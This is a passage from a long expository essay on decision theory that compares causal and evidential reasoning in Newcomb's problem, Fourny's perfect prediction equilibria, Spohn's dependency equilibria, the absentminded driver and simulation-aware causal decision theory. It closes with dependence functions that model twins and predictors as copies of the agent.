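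Newcomb's problem is a borderline case. In the simultaneous-move version, the predictor gets 1 for being right and 0 for being wrong. The procedure still works despite the ties in these payoffs. The agent can guarantee itself $1,000, which rules out the outcome where it one-boxes and the box is empty. With that outcome gone, one-boxing guarantees the agent $1,000,000, and leaving the box empty guarantees the predictor 1. Only one-boxing with a full box gives both players at least that much.

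But suppose the predictor would slightly prefer to keep its money, so that being right about a two-boxer is worth 1.01 to it. Leaving the box empty then guarantees the predictor 1.01. One-boxing with a full box gives it only 1, so no outcome survives. The predictor now reasons that if it had left the box empty, the agent would have foreseen this and taken both. Fourny's assumptions therefore change Newcomb's problem by giving the agent the special foresight that only the predictor has in the original story.

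### Games played in sequence

*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) applies the same idea to games where players take turns and see all earlier moves. In the paper's assurance game, Peter can refuse to deal with Mary, which gives both 0, or trust her. If he trusts her, she can cooperate, which gives both 1, or betray him, which gives her 2 and him −1. By backward induction, Mary would betray him, so Peter refuses.

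Now suppose the players foresee the outcome. If Peter foresaw betrayal, he would refuse and Mary would never get to move. The prediction would prevent itself from coming true, which Fourny and his co-authors compare to a time traveller killing his own grandfather. So betrayal can't be the outcome. Peter then gets 0 if he refuses and 1 if he trusts Mary, so he trusts her and she cooperates.

In general, the reasoning starts at the first move and works forward. At each move, it rules out any outcome that the player could avoid by choosing an option certain to lead to a better one, until one option is better than the others whatever happens next. Fourny and colleagues prove that this always leads to exactly one outcome, which is Pareto optimal. In another of their examples, a referee adds dollars to a pot one at a time while two players take turns choosing whether to take the pot or leave it.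 Under backward induction, the first player takes the first dollar, but in the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium the players let the pot grow to its full size.

The derivation for the assurance game never uses Mary's payoffs. If cooperating gave her −5 instead of 1, each step would be the same, and she would still cooperate even though betraying would give her 2. But if her policy were to betray, Peter would refuse and she would get 0. With these payoffs, betraying is her ex ante optimal policy, so a Perfect Prediction Equilibrium need not be the best policy for an agent whom others can predict.

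Suppose the agent can see into Newcomb's opaque box, and the predictor moves first and would rather be right about a one-boxer than about a two-boxer. In equilibrium, the predictor fills the box, and the agent leaves the $1,000 behind even though it can see that the million is already there.

### Dependency equilibria

Spohn allows for partial dependence, and so for a predictor that is sometimes wrong, by giving the players a joint probability distribution over their acts. Each player has a probability for the other's act given each of his own. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every act a player might choose has the highest expected payoff available to him, when each act's payoff is calculated with the probabilities conditional on that act.

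In a correlated equilibrium, a player who considers disobeying a suggestion keeps the same beliefs about the other player, whereas in a dependency equilibrium those beliefs change with the act he considers.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, let *c* be the probability that Bob cooperates if Ann does, and *d* the probability that he cooperates if she defects. Cooperating is worth 2*c* to her, and defecting is worth 3*d* + (1 − *d*) = 1 + 2*d*. If she might do either, the two must be equal, so *c* − *d* must be 0.5. The same condition applies to Bob. This distribution satisfies both:

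| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Ann defects | 12.5% | 37.5% |

If Ann cooperates, Bob cooperates 75% of the time, and if she defects, he cooperates 25% of the time. Either way, she expects 1.5.

There are infinitely many such equilibria. In one family, each player cooperates with the same probability *x*, from 0 (mutual defection) to 1 (mutual cooperation), and each has an expected payoff of 1 + *x*. In a second family, one player cooperates with a probability between one third and two thirds, and the other defects with that same probability. Their expected payoffs add up to 3, and the player more likely to defect gets the larger share.

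When both players are certain to cooperate, the probability of Bob's act given that Ann defects is undefined. Spohn handles this by treating certainty as the limit of distributions in which every combination of acts has a positive probability. Mutual cooperation qualifies as long as a player who defected would meet a cooperator no more than half the time.

Larger games allow still more equilibria. The Nash equilibria of a typical game are isolated points, but its dependency equilibria form a high-dimensional set, according to *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025). Some of these dependency equilibria are very bad for the players. Suppose two players get 2 each if they meet at one place, 1 each if they meet at another, and nothing if they miss each other. If each believes that the other will always go to the opposite place, they can be in a dependency equilibrium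 where both get nothing.

Spohn and two co-authors prove that no player can expect less than her guarantee in a dependency equilibrium. They also prove that any outcome at least as good for everyone as some dependency equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, so there is always a Pareto-optimal one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, choosing the Pareto-optimal equilibrium would mean mutual cooperation. But they don't defend that rule, and they leave open how to choose among equilibria.

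In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing with a full box and two-boxing with an empty one are both dependency equilibria, so dependency equilibrium doesn't tell the agent which to choose. It is also poorly suited to representing a fallible predictor. If the agent might make either choice, the probability of the million can be only 0.001 higher for a one-boxer than for a two-boxer, as in the game with a noisy signal.

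### How these concepts relate to CCBR

CCBR requires each player to believe only that the others would remain rational if she switched. Fourny also assumes that she herself would be rational and that everyone would foresee the result.

In symmetric games, the superrational outcome is one of the outcomes that CCBR allows. When everyone uses the superrational strategy, each player gets at least as much as they would if everyone used any other strategy. The superrational strategy's best payoff is therefore at least as high as any other strategy's worst payoff, so no strategy can minimax dominate it. Fourny uses this argument to show that the superrational outcome survives every round of elimination, and he also proves that it is individually rational. Any Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium of a symmetric game is superrational, so it has both properties too.

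Asymmetric games can be exceptions. Just over 8,000 of the equilibria in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, or less than 0.1%, included a strategy that CCBR excludes. This can happen because CCBR removes whole strategies, while Fourny's procedure removes single outcomes. Removing single outcomes changes what players can guarantee in later rounds of the procedure.

Dependency equilibria don't require anyone to remain rational after a switch. In the number-announcing game, Fourny's procedure, like CCBR, leaves only the highest number. But in a dependency equilibrium, both players can announce 2 if each believes that announcing a higher number would mean the other announces 1. CCBR excludes that belief.

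### Where the dependence comes from

One objection is that these concepts assume the dependence they ought to explain. Spohn himself writes that dependency equilibria "seem to be causal nonsense". If Bob saw Ann's move, his act could depend on hers, but hers couldn't also depend on his without a causal loop.

His reply is that correlated acts may have a common cause. The two prisoners might have committed crimes together for years and shaped each other's beliefs and desires. Their choices could then remain correlated after the police separate them, even though neither choice affects the other. He thinks it is too quick to conclude that players in the same situation should cooperate because they will act alike, since they would also be acting alike if they both defected. A theory of rationality has to show why cooperation is the rational choice.

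A common cause removes the need for a loop, but it doesn't show that a player should choose by these conditional probabilities. The Solo and Duo agents' choices also had a common cause with the predictor's forecasts, yet each agent gained $1,000 by taking both boxes. Spohn and his co-authors say that dependency equilibria build on EDT much as Nash equilibria build on CDT. A causal decision theorist will therefore want a further argument, such as Spohn's account of reflective decision.

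Fourny, following Dupuy, replies that players don't have to predict one another perfectly, as long as they believe that they do. This could explain why someone who believes others can predict her keeps her promises. But if the belief is wrong, a player who cooperates because of it gets nothing against a defector.

The belief might be true for machines that know one another's code, and Fourny expects his assumptions to suit such machines better than the usual assumptions do. But he notes that reading another program's code reveals only what that program actually is. Nothing ensures that, if the agent had chosen differently, the other program would have been the right one to answer that choice. He leaves the design of a set-up that matches his assumptions exactly as an open problem. He also suggests that the dependence is easier to understand if the agent may itself be the predictor's simulation.

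## Replacing the predictor with copies of the agent

An agent that may be the predictor's simulation doesn't need an unusual theory of counterfactuals to connect its choice with the prediction. Suppose the predictor runs a copy of the agent, shows it the same two boxes, and puts $1,000,000 in the real opaque box only if the copy takes only the opaque one. Because this predictor follows a fixed rule, it is no longer a player, and the agent is the only player left. The agent moves once as the copy and once for real, without knowing which move is which.

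### A one-player game with imperfect recall

| | Real run takes the opaque box | Real run takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated run takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Simulated run takes both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the agent's own earlier move in place of the forecast. The agent would do best by taking one box in the simulation and both in reality. But it has the same information each time, so the two decision points are in one information set and the agent must follow the same strategy at both. Always taking one box pays $1,000,000 and always taking both pays $1,000. An agent that takes one box with probability *p*, independently in each run, expects *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, so it can't do better by randomising than by always taking one box.

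A game has imperfect recall if a player loses information that he had earlier. Game theorists mostly avoided such games until Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) returned to them in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. They call the special case in which a player can pass through the same information set twice, as the agent does here, "absentmindedness". They also mention an older interpretation, in which the player is an organisation whose members share the same interests and follow the same instructions. This interpretation fits several copies of one program well.

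A two-boxer can accept all of this as advice to whoever writes the program, but it doesn't yet give the agent facing the boxes a reason to take only one.

### The agent's view at the boxes

Let *s* be the agent's probability that it is the copy. If it is the copy, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the real box, which is worth $1,000,000 to the real agent. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs $1,000. Under CDT, the expected value of one-boxing therefore exceeds that of two-boxing by *s* × $1,000,000 − (1 − *s*) × $1,000. If the agent thinks both possibilities are equally likely, the difference is $499,500.

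The difference is positive whenever *s* is above 1/1,001 (just under 0.1%). The threshold in Weber's game was slightly higher, at 1/1,000, because Weber's two-boxer always collects the extra $1,000, while a copy that takes both boxes collects nothing.

The other run's choice doesn't affect the calculation. A filled box is worth $1,000,000 to the real agent whether it takes one box or both, and the transparent box is worth $1,000 whichever choice the copy made. One-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable policy when the two runs are equally likely, so the recasting gives a definite answer.

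The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed this argument in 2005, and Neal proposed it in 2006. It doesn't require backward causation because, as *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* points out, only the copy's choice affects the contents, and the copy chooses first. In a reply to that essay, Neal compared the agent to someone who knows she is descended from a famous person but not whether she is the person's grandchild or great-grandchild. Uncertainty about one's place in the world is common, and CDT has no special difficulty with it.

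### A predictor that is right 75% of the time

With one simulated run and one real run, equal probabilities seem natural. Assigning probabilities is harder when the number of runs is uncertain. Cooper and colleagues model their 75% accurate predictor as one that tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the box at random. On tails, it runs a copy of the agent and fills the box only if the copy takes one box. A one-boxer finds the million half the time on heads and always on tails, or 75% of the time overall, and a two-boxer finds it 25% of the time. As before, one-boxing is worth $750,000 ex ante and two-boxing $251,000.

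An agent at the boxes could now be in any of three positions: the real run after heads, the real run after tails, or the simulated run after tails. Its probabilities for them are self-locating beliefs, and philosophers disagree about how to assign them. In the usual example, experimenters put Sleeping Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. The problem is what probability she should give to heads when she wakes.

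*Halfing* keeps her probability for heads at one half, because she knew in advance that she would wake up at least once and has learned nothing new. *Thirding* gives each position a probability proportional to how often it is expected to occur. Over many repetitions, a third of her awakenings follow heads, so her probability for heads is one third.

| | Real, after heads | Real, after tails | Simulated, after tails | CDT's gain from taking one box |
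|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | $249,250 |
| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | $332,667 |

CDT recommends one box under either rule because the stakes are so lopsided. The rules lead to different choices if the transparent box holds more money, say $400,000. One-boxing still has the higher ex ante value, at $750,000 against $650,000. A CDT agent that uses thirding takes one box, because it expects to gain about $67,000 by doing so. With halfing, it expects to lose $50,000 by taking one box, so it takes both.

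EDT needs the other rule. An EDT agent assumes that all its copies choose as it does, so it already counts the effect of its choice in every run. If it also uses thirding, it gives extra weight to the world with more runs and so counts that world twice. The table shows how much money the transparent box can hold before each combination of decision theory and rule switches to taking both boxes.

| How the agent decides | Takes one box if the transparent box holds less than |
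|---|---|
| Ex ante optimal policy | $500,000 |
| CDT with thirding | $500,000 |
| CDT with halfing | $333,333 |
| EDT with halfing | $500,000 |
| EDT with thirding | $666,667 |

The same pattern appears when we return to the standard $1,000 and vary how often the predictor runs a copy. If it runs one with probability *c* and otherwise guesses at random, its accuracy is (1 + *c*)/2. CDT with thirding then recommends taking one box when *c* is above 0.001, or accuracy is above 0.5005. EDT has the same accuracy threshold in the original problem.

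Piccione and Rubinstein use a bet to show what can go wrong with halfing. Suppose that every time the agent reaches the decision, someone offers it a bet that wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. A CDT agent that uses halfing accepts, because it expects to gain five cents. But after tails it reaches the decision twice and accepts both times, so it wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half. An EDT agent with the same beliefs would decline, because it expects that if it accepts, its other run will too. Piccione and Rubinstein adopt thirding for most of their analysis but say they have no firm view about which rule is right.

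### The absentminded driver

Their best-known example is a man planning his drive home from a bar. The second exit on the highway takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and if he passes both exits he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

If he can't randomise, his best plan is to keep driving, for a payoff of 1. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving the highway seems to be worth 2. He wants to abandon his plan even though he has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences haven't changed.

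Randomising improves the plan without obviously removing the conflict. If the driver continues with probability *p* at each exit, his expected payoff is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 when *p* is 2/3. When he reaches an exit under this plan, thirding gives a probability of 3/5 that it is the first. If he then looks for the best single value of *p* to use from there on, he again wants to change his plan. The only policy he would not want to change is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of only 32/27, or about 1.19.

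That test repeats the mistake of EDT with thirding, because it weights the longer trips more heavily and also lets the driver change his behaviour at both exits. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore consider a driver who decides only about the exit in front of him and expects to follow his original plan at any other. Leaving now yields 4 if this is the second exit, so its expected payoff is 8/5. Continuing yields 1 if this is the second exit. If this is the first, he will leave at the next exit a third of the time and otherwise reach the motel, which gives an expected payoff of 2. Continuing is therefore also worth 8/5 overall, so he has no reason to depart from the optimal plan.

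With halfing, the probability that this is the first exit is 2/3. Leaving is then worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so a CDT driver would keep driving. The optimal plan is therefore not ratifiable for him.

Piccione and Rubinstein leave open whether the driver should treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. They see some appeal in assuming instead that whatever he decides now, he would decide again. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no paradox, because planning and acting call for different considerations.

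### Why the ex ante optimal policy is always ratifiable

The driver's indifference is an instance of a theorem. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that, in a one-player game of this kind, every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable for CDT with thirding. The theorem applies to any predictor problem that depends on the agent only through exact copies of it.

To see why, suppose the driver shifts his policy slightly towards leaving the highway. Each time he reaches an exit, there is a tiny extra chance that he leaves. The chance that the shift matters twice on one trip is far smaller, so we can ignore it. The effect on his ex ante payoff is then proportional to a sum over the exits of the expected number of times he reaches each exit, multiplied by what he gains from leaving there and nowhere else. Thirding gives each exit a probability proportional to the same expected number, so CDT's estimate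 of the gain from leaving has the same sign as the effect of the shift. If the policy is already optimal, no small shift can improve it, so CDT's estimate can't be positive.

With a 75% accurate predictor, the gain from taking one box is $332,667 under CDT with thirding, and the agent makes the decision 1.5 times on average. Multiplying the two gives $499,000, the ex ante difference between one-boxing and two-boxing.

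Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, later proved a version of the theorem for updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent follows the policy that is best as judged before it observes anything. In her version, the agent acts on its current observation and remembers nothing earlier, but its observations may differ between runs. An agent using CDT with thirding would keep to any policy that UDT selects in such a problem, whatever it observes.

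Taylor's version covers counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor runs a copy of the agent, tells it that the coin landed tails, and gives the real agent $1,000,000 if the copy pays. A CDT agent usually refuses to pay, since the coin has already landed. But an agent that hears "tails" may be the copy. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* gives each possibility a probability of one half, so paying has an expected gain of $499,950 and a CDT agent pays. UDT also recommends paying.

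### Getting stuck at the first exit

The converse of the theorem is false, because a ratifiable policy can be far from optimal. If the driver instead gets 1 for taking the first exit, 0 for taking the second and 2 for passing both, he should keep driving. But if he expects to leave at every exit, he is sure that this is the first, because he would never reach the second. If he continued, he would leave at the next exit and get 0. Leaving now gets him 1, so he leaves.

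If he continues with probability *p*, his ex ante payoff is 1 − *p* + 2*p*². Three policies are ratifiable.

| Chance of continuing at each exit | Ex ante payoff | What CDT with thirding finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Continuing once would lead to the second exit, worth 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.875 | Leaving and continuing are equally good |
| 1 | 2 | Continuing is better at both exits |

The middle row is the worst policy available to him. It passes the test because small shifts in policy have no effect on the payoff at a minimum, just as they have none at a maximum. Cooper and colleagues state the general condition, which comes from earlier work by Oesterheld and Conitzer. When all the dependence comes from exact copies, a policy is ratifiable for CDT with thirding if and only if no small shift towards any one act would raise its ex ante payoff.

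Newcomb's problem avoids this trap only when one copy's choice is enough to fill the box. Suppose the predictor runs two copies and fills the box only if both take one box. An agent that expects to take both boxes thinks it has a 2/3 chance of being a copy, in which case taking one box would achieve nothing because the other copy will take both. It thinks it has a 1/3 chance of being real, in which case taking one box would lose it $1,000. It therefore takes both boxes and gets $1,000, although always taking one box is also ratifiable and would pay $1,000,000.

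So CDT can justify the optimal policy to an agent that already expects to follow it, but may not lead an agent to that policy. UDT avoids this problem by choosing among whole policies. EDT with halfing also avoids it in these examples, because an agent that expects all its copies to choose alike compares 2 with 1 on the highway and $1,000,000 with $1,000 at the boxes. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) treats a general form of EDT with halfing as one of two natural equilibrium concepts for games with imperfect recall.

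### Neal's case for both answers

Most predictors don't run copies of the agent. Neal argues that the right choice depends on how the predictor works, and that CDT recommends that choice in every case.

He begins with the statistical predictor, which sorts people into categories. It can find out how many in each would take one box by tricking a sample of people into thinking they face the real choice. Suppose 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the rest belong to one in which 55% do. If the predictor forecasts what most people in each category do, it correctly predicts about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If it instead forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one, it correctly predicts about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. A participant who doesn't know enough about the categories to work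 out her own forecast can reasonably apply that 77% to herself, so EDT and CDT disagree about what she should do.

Neal thinks she should take both boxes, and he reaches this conclusion through two easier cases. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Nearly everyone agrees that a person who enjoys smoking should smoke. Defenders of EDT can agree too, because a smoker can already infer from her craving that she probably has the lesion, so smoking gives her no further evidence of it. Neal blocks this reply by supposing that everyone has the same craving and that the lesion instead affects which decision theory people find convincing, and he still thinks she should smoke.

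His other case is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes one forecast for everybody, based on what the majority would do. The participants know the size of the majority, say 80%, but not which choice it favours. Someone who takes one box learns that the majority probably does too and that the opaque box is probably full, so EDT recommends taking one box. But the opaque box has the same contents for everyone, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, who can't claim that their choice made them richer.

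In both cases, the choice and the bad outcome are correlated only because they share a cause that the person is uncertain about. Neal says the same of the statistical predictor, except that the shared causes are many and obscure, such as genes, schooling and books. If she knew all of these causes, she should take both boxes whatever they were, so he concludes that she should also take both without knowing them.

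A committed one-boxer will reject the last step. Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, replies that learning the causes changes the problem, because the agent's choice then stops being evidence about the box. A choice that is rational after the agent learns the causes may not be rational before. Neal's examples make the causal view more attractive, but they don't refute someone who would also take one box in the impersonal problem.

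Neal treats near-perfect prediction differently because he thinks it requires simulating the person. A choice may depend on a stray memory or a broken pencil, which no set of categories would capture. A participant who knows this can't tell whether she is the simulation, so CDT tells her to take one box, with an expected gain of $499,500. EDT also recommends one box, but puts the gain at $999,000 multiplied by the predictor's accuracy. When the accuracy is close to 1, this is about twice the CDT figure because EDT counts the effect of the simulation and the real participant choosing the same way.

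If Neal is right, the strong intuition that one should take one box against an almost infallible predictor doesn't support EDT over CDT. But his claim that accuracy requires simulation is about human beings. Someone can predict a short script that always prints "one box" by reading it, without creating a copy that could wonder whether it is the original. An AI agent therefore can't conclude from the predictor's high accuracy alone that it may be a copy.

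Neal also considers a predictor whose simulations are unreliable, so it runs three and follows the majority. He assumes that the participant can choose to randomise, and that every run then takes one box with the same probability *p*. The majority takes one box with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, so the real participant's expected payoff is $1,000,000 × (3*p*² − 2*p*³) + $1,000 × (1 − *p*). The best *p* is about 0.99983, which is worth eight cents more than always taking one box. A single copy that takes both boxes will almost always be outvoted, so with a very small chance of taking both, the expected gain from the extra $1,000 is larger than the expected loss from missing the $1,000,000.

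The same value of *p* is ratifiable from the participant's point of view. She thinks she is real with probability 1/4, in which case one-boxing costs her $1,000. She thinks she is a copy with probability 3/4, but then her choice matters only if the other two copies disagree, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The expected gain and loss cancel when *p* is 0.99983. Neal takes this to show that one shouldn't think of the runs as a single person who necessarily makes a single choice. But always taking both boxes is also ratifiable, because one dissenting copy can't change a majority. A participant who expects to take both boxes will do so and leave with $1,000.

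### Whether the copy cares, and whether it can tell

The argument for one-boxing assumes that the copy wants the real agent to get the money. A copy that cared only about itself would gain nothing from either choice, since the predictor will probably shut it down. Neal points out that such an agent should decide as if it were real, in which case CDT again recommends taking both boxes. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* concedes that the assumption may fail.

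Neal finds it hard to believe that the copy would be completely indifferent to the real participant, because their thoughts are almost identical and the copy is never sure that she isn't the real one. Only a little concern is needed. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, one-boxing is better as long as it values a dollar for its real counterpart at more than a tenth of a cent for itself. Whether a program has this concern depends on how its designer specified the goal. An agent that wants to increase the balance of a particular bank account still wants that when it is simulated. An agent that wants only to receive money in its current run has no reason, when simulated, to care what its real counterpart receives, so a predictor that simulates it will leave the box empty.

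The other assumption is that the copy can't tell that it is a copy. This holds for a deterministic program that receives exactly the same input in both runs. Neal notes that an operator could easily arrange this by keeping the program in an artificial environment with no link to the outside world. Any difference in the input is a possible clue. Suppose some detail appears in every real run but in only one simulated run in 2,000. An agent that sees the detail has a 1/2,001 probability of being a copy, which is below the threshold of 1/1,001, so it takes both boxes. An agent that doesn't see it knows that it is a copy and takes one. The real agent then expects $1,000,500, and the predictor is wrong 1,999 times in 2,000.

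A predictor that relies on simulation can therefore predict such an agent accurately only if the simulation is convincing. This supports the recasting in one respect, since an agent with good evidence that the simulator is accurate also has good evidence that it couldn't recognise a simulation from inside. But some two-boxers will object, as they can to Heppe's game, that this isn't Newcomb's problem, because the agent thinks the predictor may not have filled the box yet. Neal accepts that the problem can be read their way, but he would then say that Newcomb's problem with a near-perfect predictor can't occur.

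Neal's reasoning also depends on a functionalist view of consciousness, which holds that an accurate simulation of a person has its own experiences. If simulations have no experiences, a conscious person knows she is real. Neal would then treat the simulation as another source of statistics and take both boxes. He is more hesitant about AI participants, because it is unclear whether two identical runs of a program would be two conscious beings or one.

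Cooper and colleagues suggest a way to avoid the question of experience. If behavior is what matters, an agent might think it could be anything that is certain to act exactly as it does, including a forecast in the predictor's mind. It could then use the same self-locating beliefs even if the predictor never ran a copy. These beliefs are harder to justify than a belief about which run of a program one is, and the approach needs further work for forecasts that only resemble the agent.

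## Handling a predictor or twin that only resembles the agent

The theorem that every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable covers problems where all the dependence comes from exact copies of the agent. A twin who hesitates where the agent is decisive isn't an exact copy, and neither is a forecast based on how similar agents behaved. Cooper and colleagues ask when a problem involving such a twin or forecast can be rewritten as a game whose only player is the agent, moving several times as copies of itself.

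### Dependence functions

A dependence function takes the agent's policy as input and returns the policy of a predictor, twin or other part of the environment. If the agent takes one box with probability *p*, a predictor that is right 75% of the time fills the box with probability 0.25 + 0.5*p*. For an exact copy, the function is *F*(*p*) = *p*. For an opponent whose strategy the agent can treat as fixed, the function is constant.

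The function describes how the agent thinks the two policies vary together, but not why. The same function could describe a twin with the same upbringing or a predictor with a statistical model, and Cooper and colleagues take the function as given. Once the agent chooses a policy, the dependence functions determine every other party's policy. Each party then draws its moves independently from its own policy until the problem ends and the agent receives a payoff.

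This model leaves out what each party observes. Twins in differently coloured shoes may still reason alike, but if a CDT agent concludes from the shoes that she can't be her twin, she will see no way for her choice to affect her twin's. Cooper and colleagues therefore let the agent give some probability to being anything whose policy depends on hers, even if its observations differ from hers.

### Twins who reason alike

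Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who have robbed a bank. Theodora takes a sleeping drug that stops her forming memories, and she wakes twice to face the decision. If she defects either time, Dorothea suffers as if Theodora had defected in the usual game. Dorothea's payoffs are as follows:

| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
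|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability *F*(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. Theodora is the more indecisive twin, cooperating one time in six if Dorothea never does and five times in six if Dorothea always does. Dorothea earns 2 more if she defects, whatever Theodora does, and 3 more if Theodora cooperates twice, whatever Dorothea does. Dorothea's ex ante payoff is therefore 2(1 − *p*) + 3*F*(*p*)².

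Exact copies can reproduce this dependence. Suppose that each time Theodora wakes, she runs three simulations of Dorothea, then copies the majority with probability 5/6 and does the opposite with probability 1/6. The majority cooperates with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, so Theodora cooperates with probability 1/6 + (2/3)(3*p*² − 2*p*³), which equals *F*(*p*).

In this version, Dorothea decides seven times, six times as a simulation and once for real. Thirding gives each run the same probability, so she assigns probability 1/7 to being real and 6/7 to being simulated.

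If Dorothea is real, cooperating lowers her payoff by 2. If she is simulated, her choice changes the majority only when the other two copies disagree, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Changing the majority raises Theodora's chance of cooperating on that occasion from 1/6 to 5/6. Theodora's cooperation then adds 3 to Dorothea's payoff, but only if Theodora also cooperates on the other occasion, which has probability *F*(*p*). Under CDT, the expected payoff from cooperating therefore exceeds that from defecting by (6/7) × 4*p*(1 − *p*)*F*(*p*) − (1/7) × 2, and three policies are ratifiable.

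| Chance that Dorothea cooperates | Ex ante payoff | Why the policy is ratifiable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | One vote can't change a unanimous majority, so she defects |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 | Cooperating and defecting are equally good |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 | Cooperating and defecting are equally good |

Cooperating 88% of the time is the ex ante optimal policy, and cooperating 36% of the time is the worst. The worst policy is also unstable, because Dorothea would prefer to cooperate if she expected to cooperate slightly more often, and to defect if she expected to cooperate slightly less often. Always cooperating isn't ratifiable, because one defecting copy would not change the vote.

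Theodora doesn't really run three simulations, and other models fit her behaviour equally well. In one such model, she runs a fourth simulation on each occasion and ignores it. Dorothea would then think she was simulated with probability 8/9 instead of 6/7. The same policies would still be ratifiable, because the extra simulations reduce the weight of the gains and losses in the same proportion. The recommendation therefore depends only on the dependence function, while Dorothea's probability of being real also depends on an arbitrary choice of model.

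### What a fixed number of copies can reproduce

Theodora's formula contains a negative coefficient, −4/3, but it disappears if we multiply the shorter terms by *p* + (1 − *p*), which equals 1, until every term has three factors:

*F*(*p*) = (5/6)*p*³ + (5/2)*p*²(1 − *p*) + (1/2)*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1/6)(1 − *p*)³

Each term now corresponds to one possible vote. There are three orders in which two copies cooperate and one defects, so dividing 5/2 by three gives 5/6, the probability that Theodora cooperates after such a vote.

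The general condition is that the dependence function must be a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts that can be written with no negative coefficients. Any fixed number of copies produces such a polynomial, because the probability of each sequence of acts is a product of the act probabilities, and the response to each sequence is a probability, so it can't be negative. Conversely, expanding such a polynomial as above gives the response to each vote.

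The number of copies of the agent may have to exceed the highest power of *p* in the formula for the twin's behavior. Suppose the twin cooperates with probability 1 − 3*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's probability of cooperating. With two copies, the twin would have to cooperate with a negative probability when they disagree. Three copies are enough because the formula equals *p*³ + (1 − *p*)³, so the twin can cooperate exactly when all three make the same choice.

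When there are only two acts, a non-constant polynomial passes the test if it never reaches 0 or 1 while the agent is randomising. The function 4*p*(1 − *p*), which fails, describes a twin who always defects if the agent never cooperates, and always cooperates if the agent tosses a fair coin. If her behaviour depended only on what copies of the agent did, she would have to defect whenever all of them defected. But copies that each toss a fair coin will sometimes all defect, so she could not always cooperate in that case.

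If the function passes, all the results for exact copies apply. A designer can also use methods for games with imperfect recall, such as those in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), which handle repeated visits to one information set by combining CDT with matching self-locating beliefs.

### Approximating other functions

In another version of the example, Dorothea takes a medicine that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2. If she would otherwise cooperate with probability *p*, she now does so with probability 0.8*p* + 0.1. She expects Theodora to cooperate on both occasions with this same probability, and so on each occasion with probability √(0.8*p* + 0.1). Dorothea's ex ante payoff is 2.1 + 0.8*p*, so she should always cooperate.

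A square root isn't a polynomial, so no fixed number of copies can reproduce it exactly. But Theodora could run many copies and take the square root of the fraction that cooperate. With enough copies, that fraction is almost certainly close to *p*. The same method works for any continuous function, because a small error in *p* causes only a small error in the result, so she can make the approximation as accurate as she likes by running more copies. If a function has a jump, this method can't approximate it closely everywhere, because polynomials have no jumps.

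Cooper and colleagues prove that the optimal policies of these approximate problems converge to optimal policies of the original problem. With *N* copies on each occasion, each copy has only about 1/*N* of the influence, but Dorothea is correspondingly more likely to be a copy. The two effects cancel. For large *N*, her expected gain from cooperating is about 0.8/(2*N* + 1), which is small but positive, so always cooperating is the only ratifiable policy.

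Convergence by itself is weak support for a policy. Adding tiny waves to the approximating function can make a policy at the top or bottom of a wave ratifiable, so carefully chosen waves can make almost any policy the limit of ratifiable ones. If there is a unique optimal policy, it has stronger support because it is a limit of ratifiable policies for every sequence of approximations.

Letting the number of copies vary removes some of the need for approximation. Probabilists have studied the same question by asking when tosses of a coin with unknown bias *p* can be used to imitate a coin with bias *f*(*p*). *Fast simulation of new coins from old* (2005) recounts that Keane and O'Brien proved in 1994 that this is possible if *f* is constant, or if it is continuous and doesn't come too close to 0 or 1. *Nearly optimal Bernoulli factories for linear functions* (2013) explains that the procedure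 must end eventually but may take any number of tosses. The function 4*p*(1 − *p*) still fails, but *New coins from old* (Mossel and Peres, 2005) shows that coin tosses can reproduce √*p* exactly. Theodora could therefore match her square root exactly with no limit on the number of simulations.

### Matching only the slope

Ratifiability depends only on changes of act at a single decision, so a model used to justify a policy to a CDT agent needs to be accurate only for small departures from that policy. Cooper and colleagues call such a model a local approximation. It exists exactly when the dependence function is differentiable at the policy, meaning it has a well-defined slope there.

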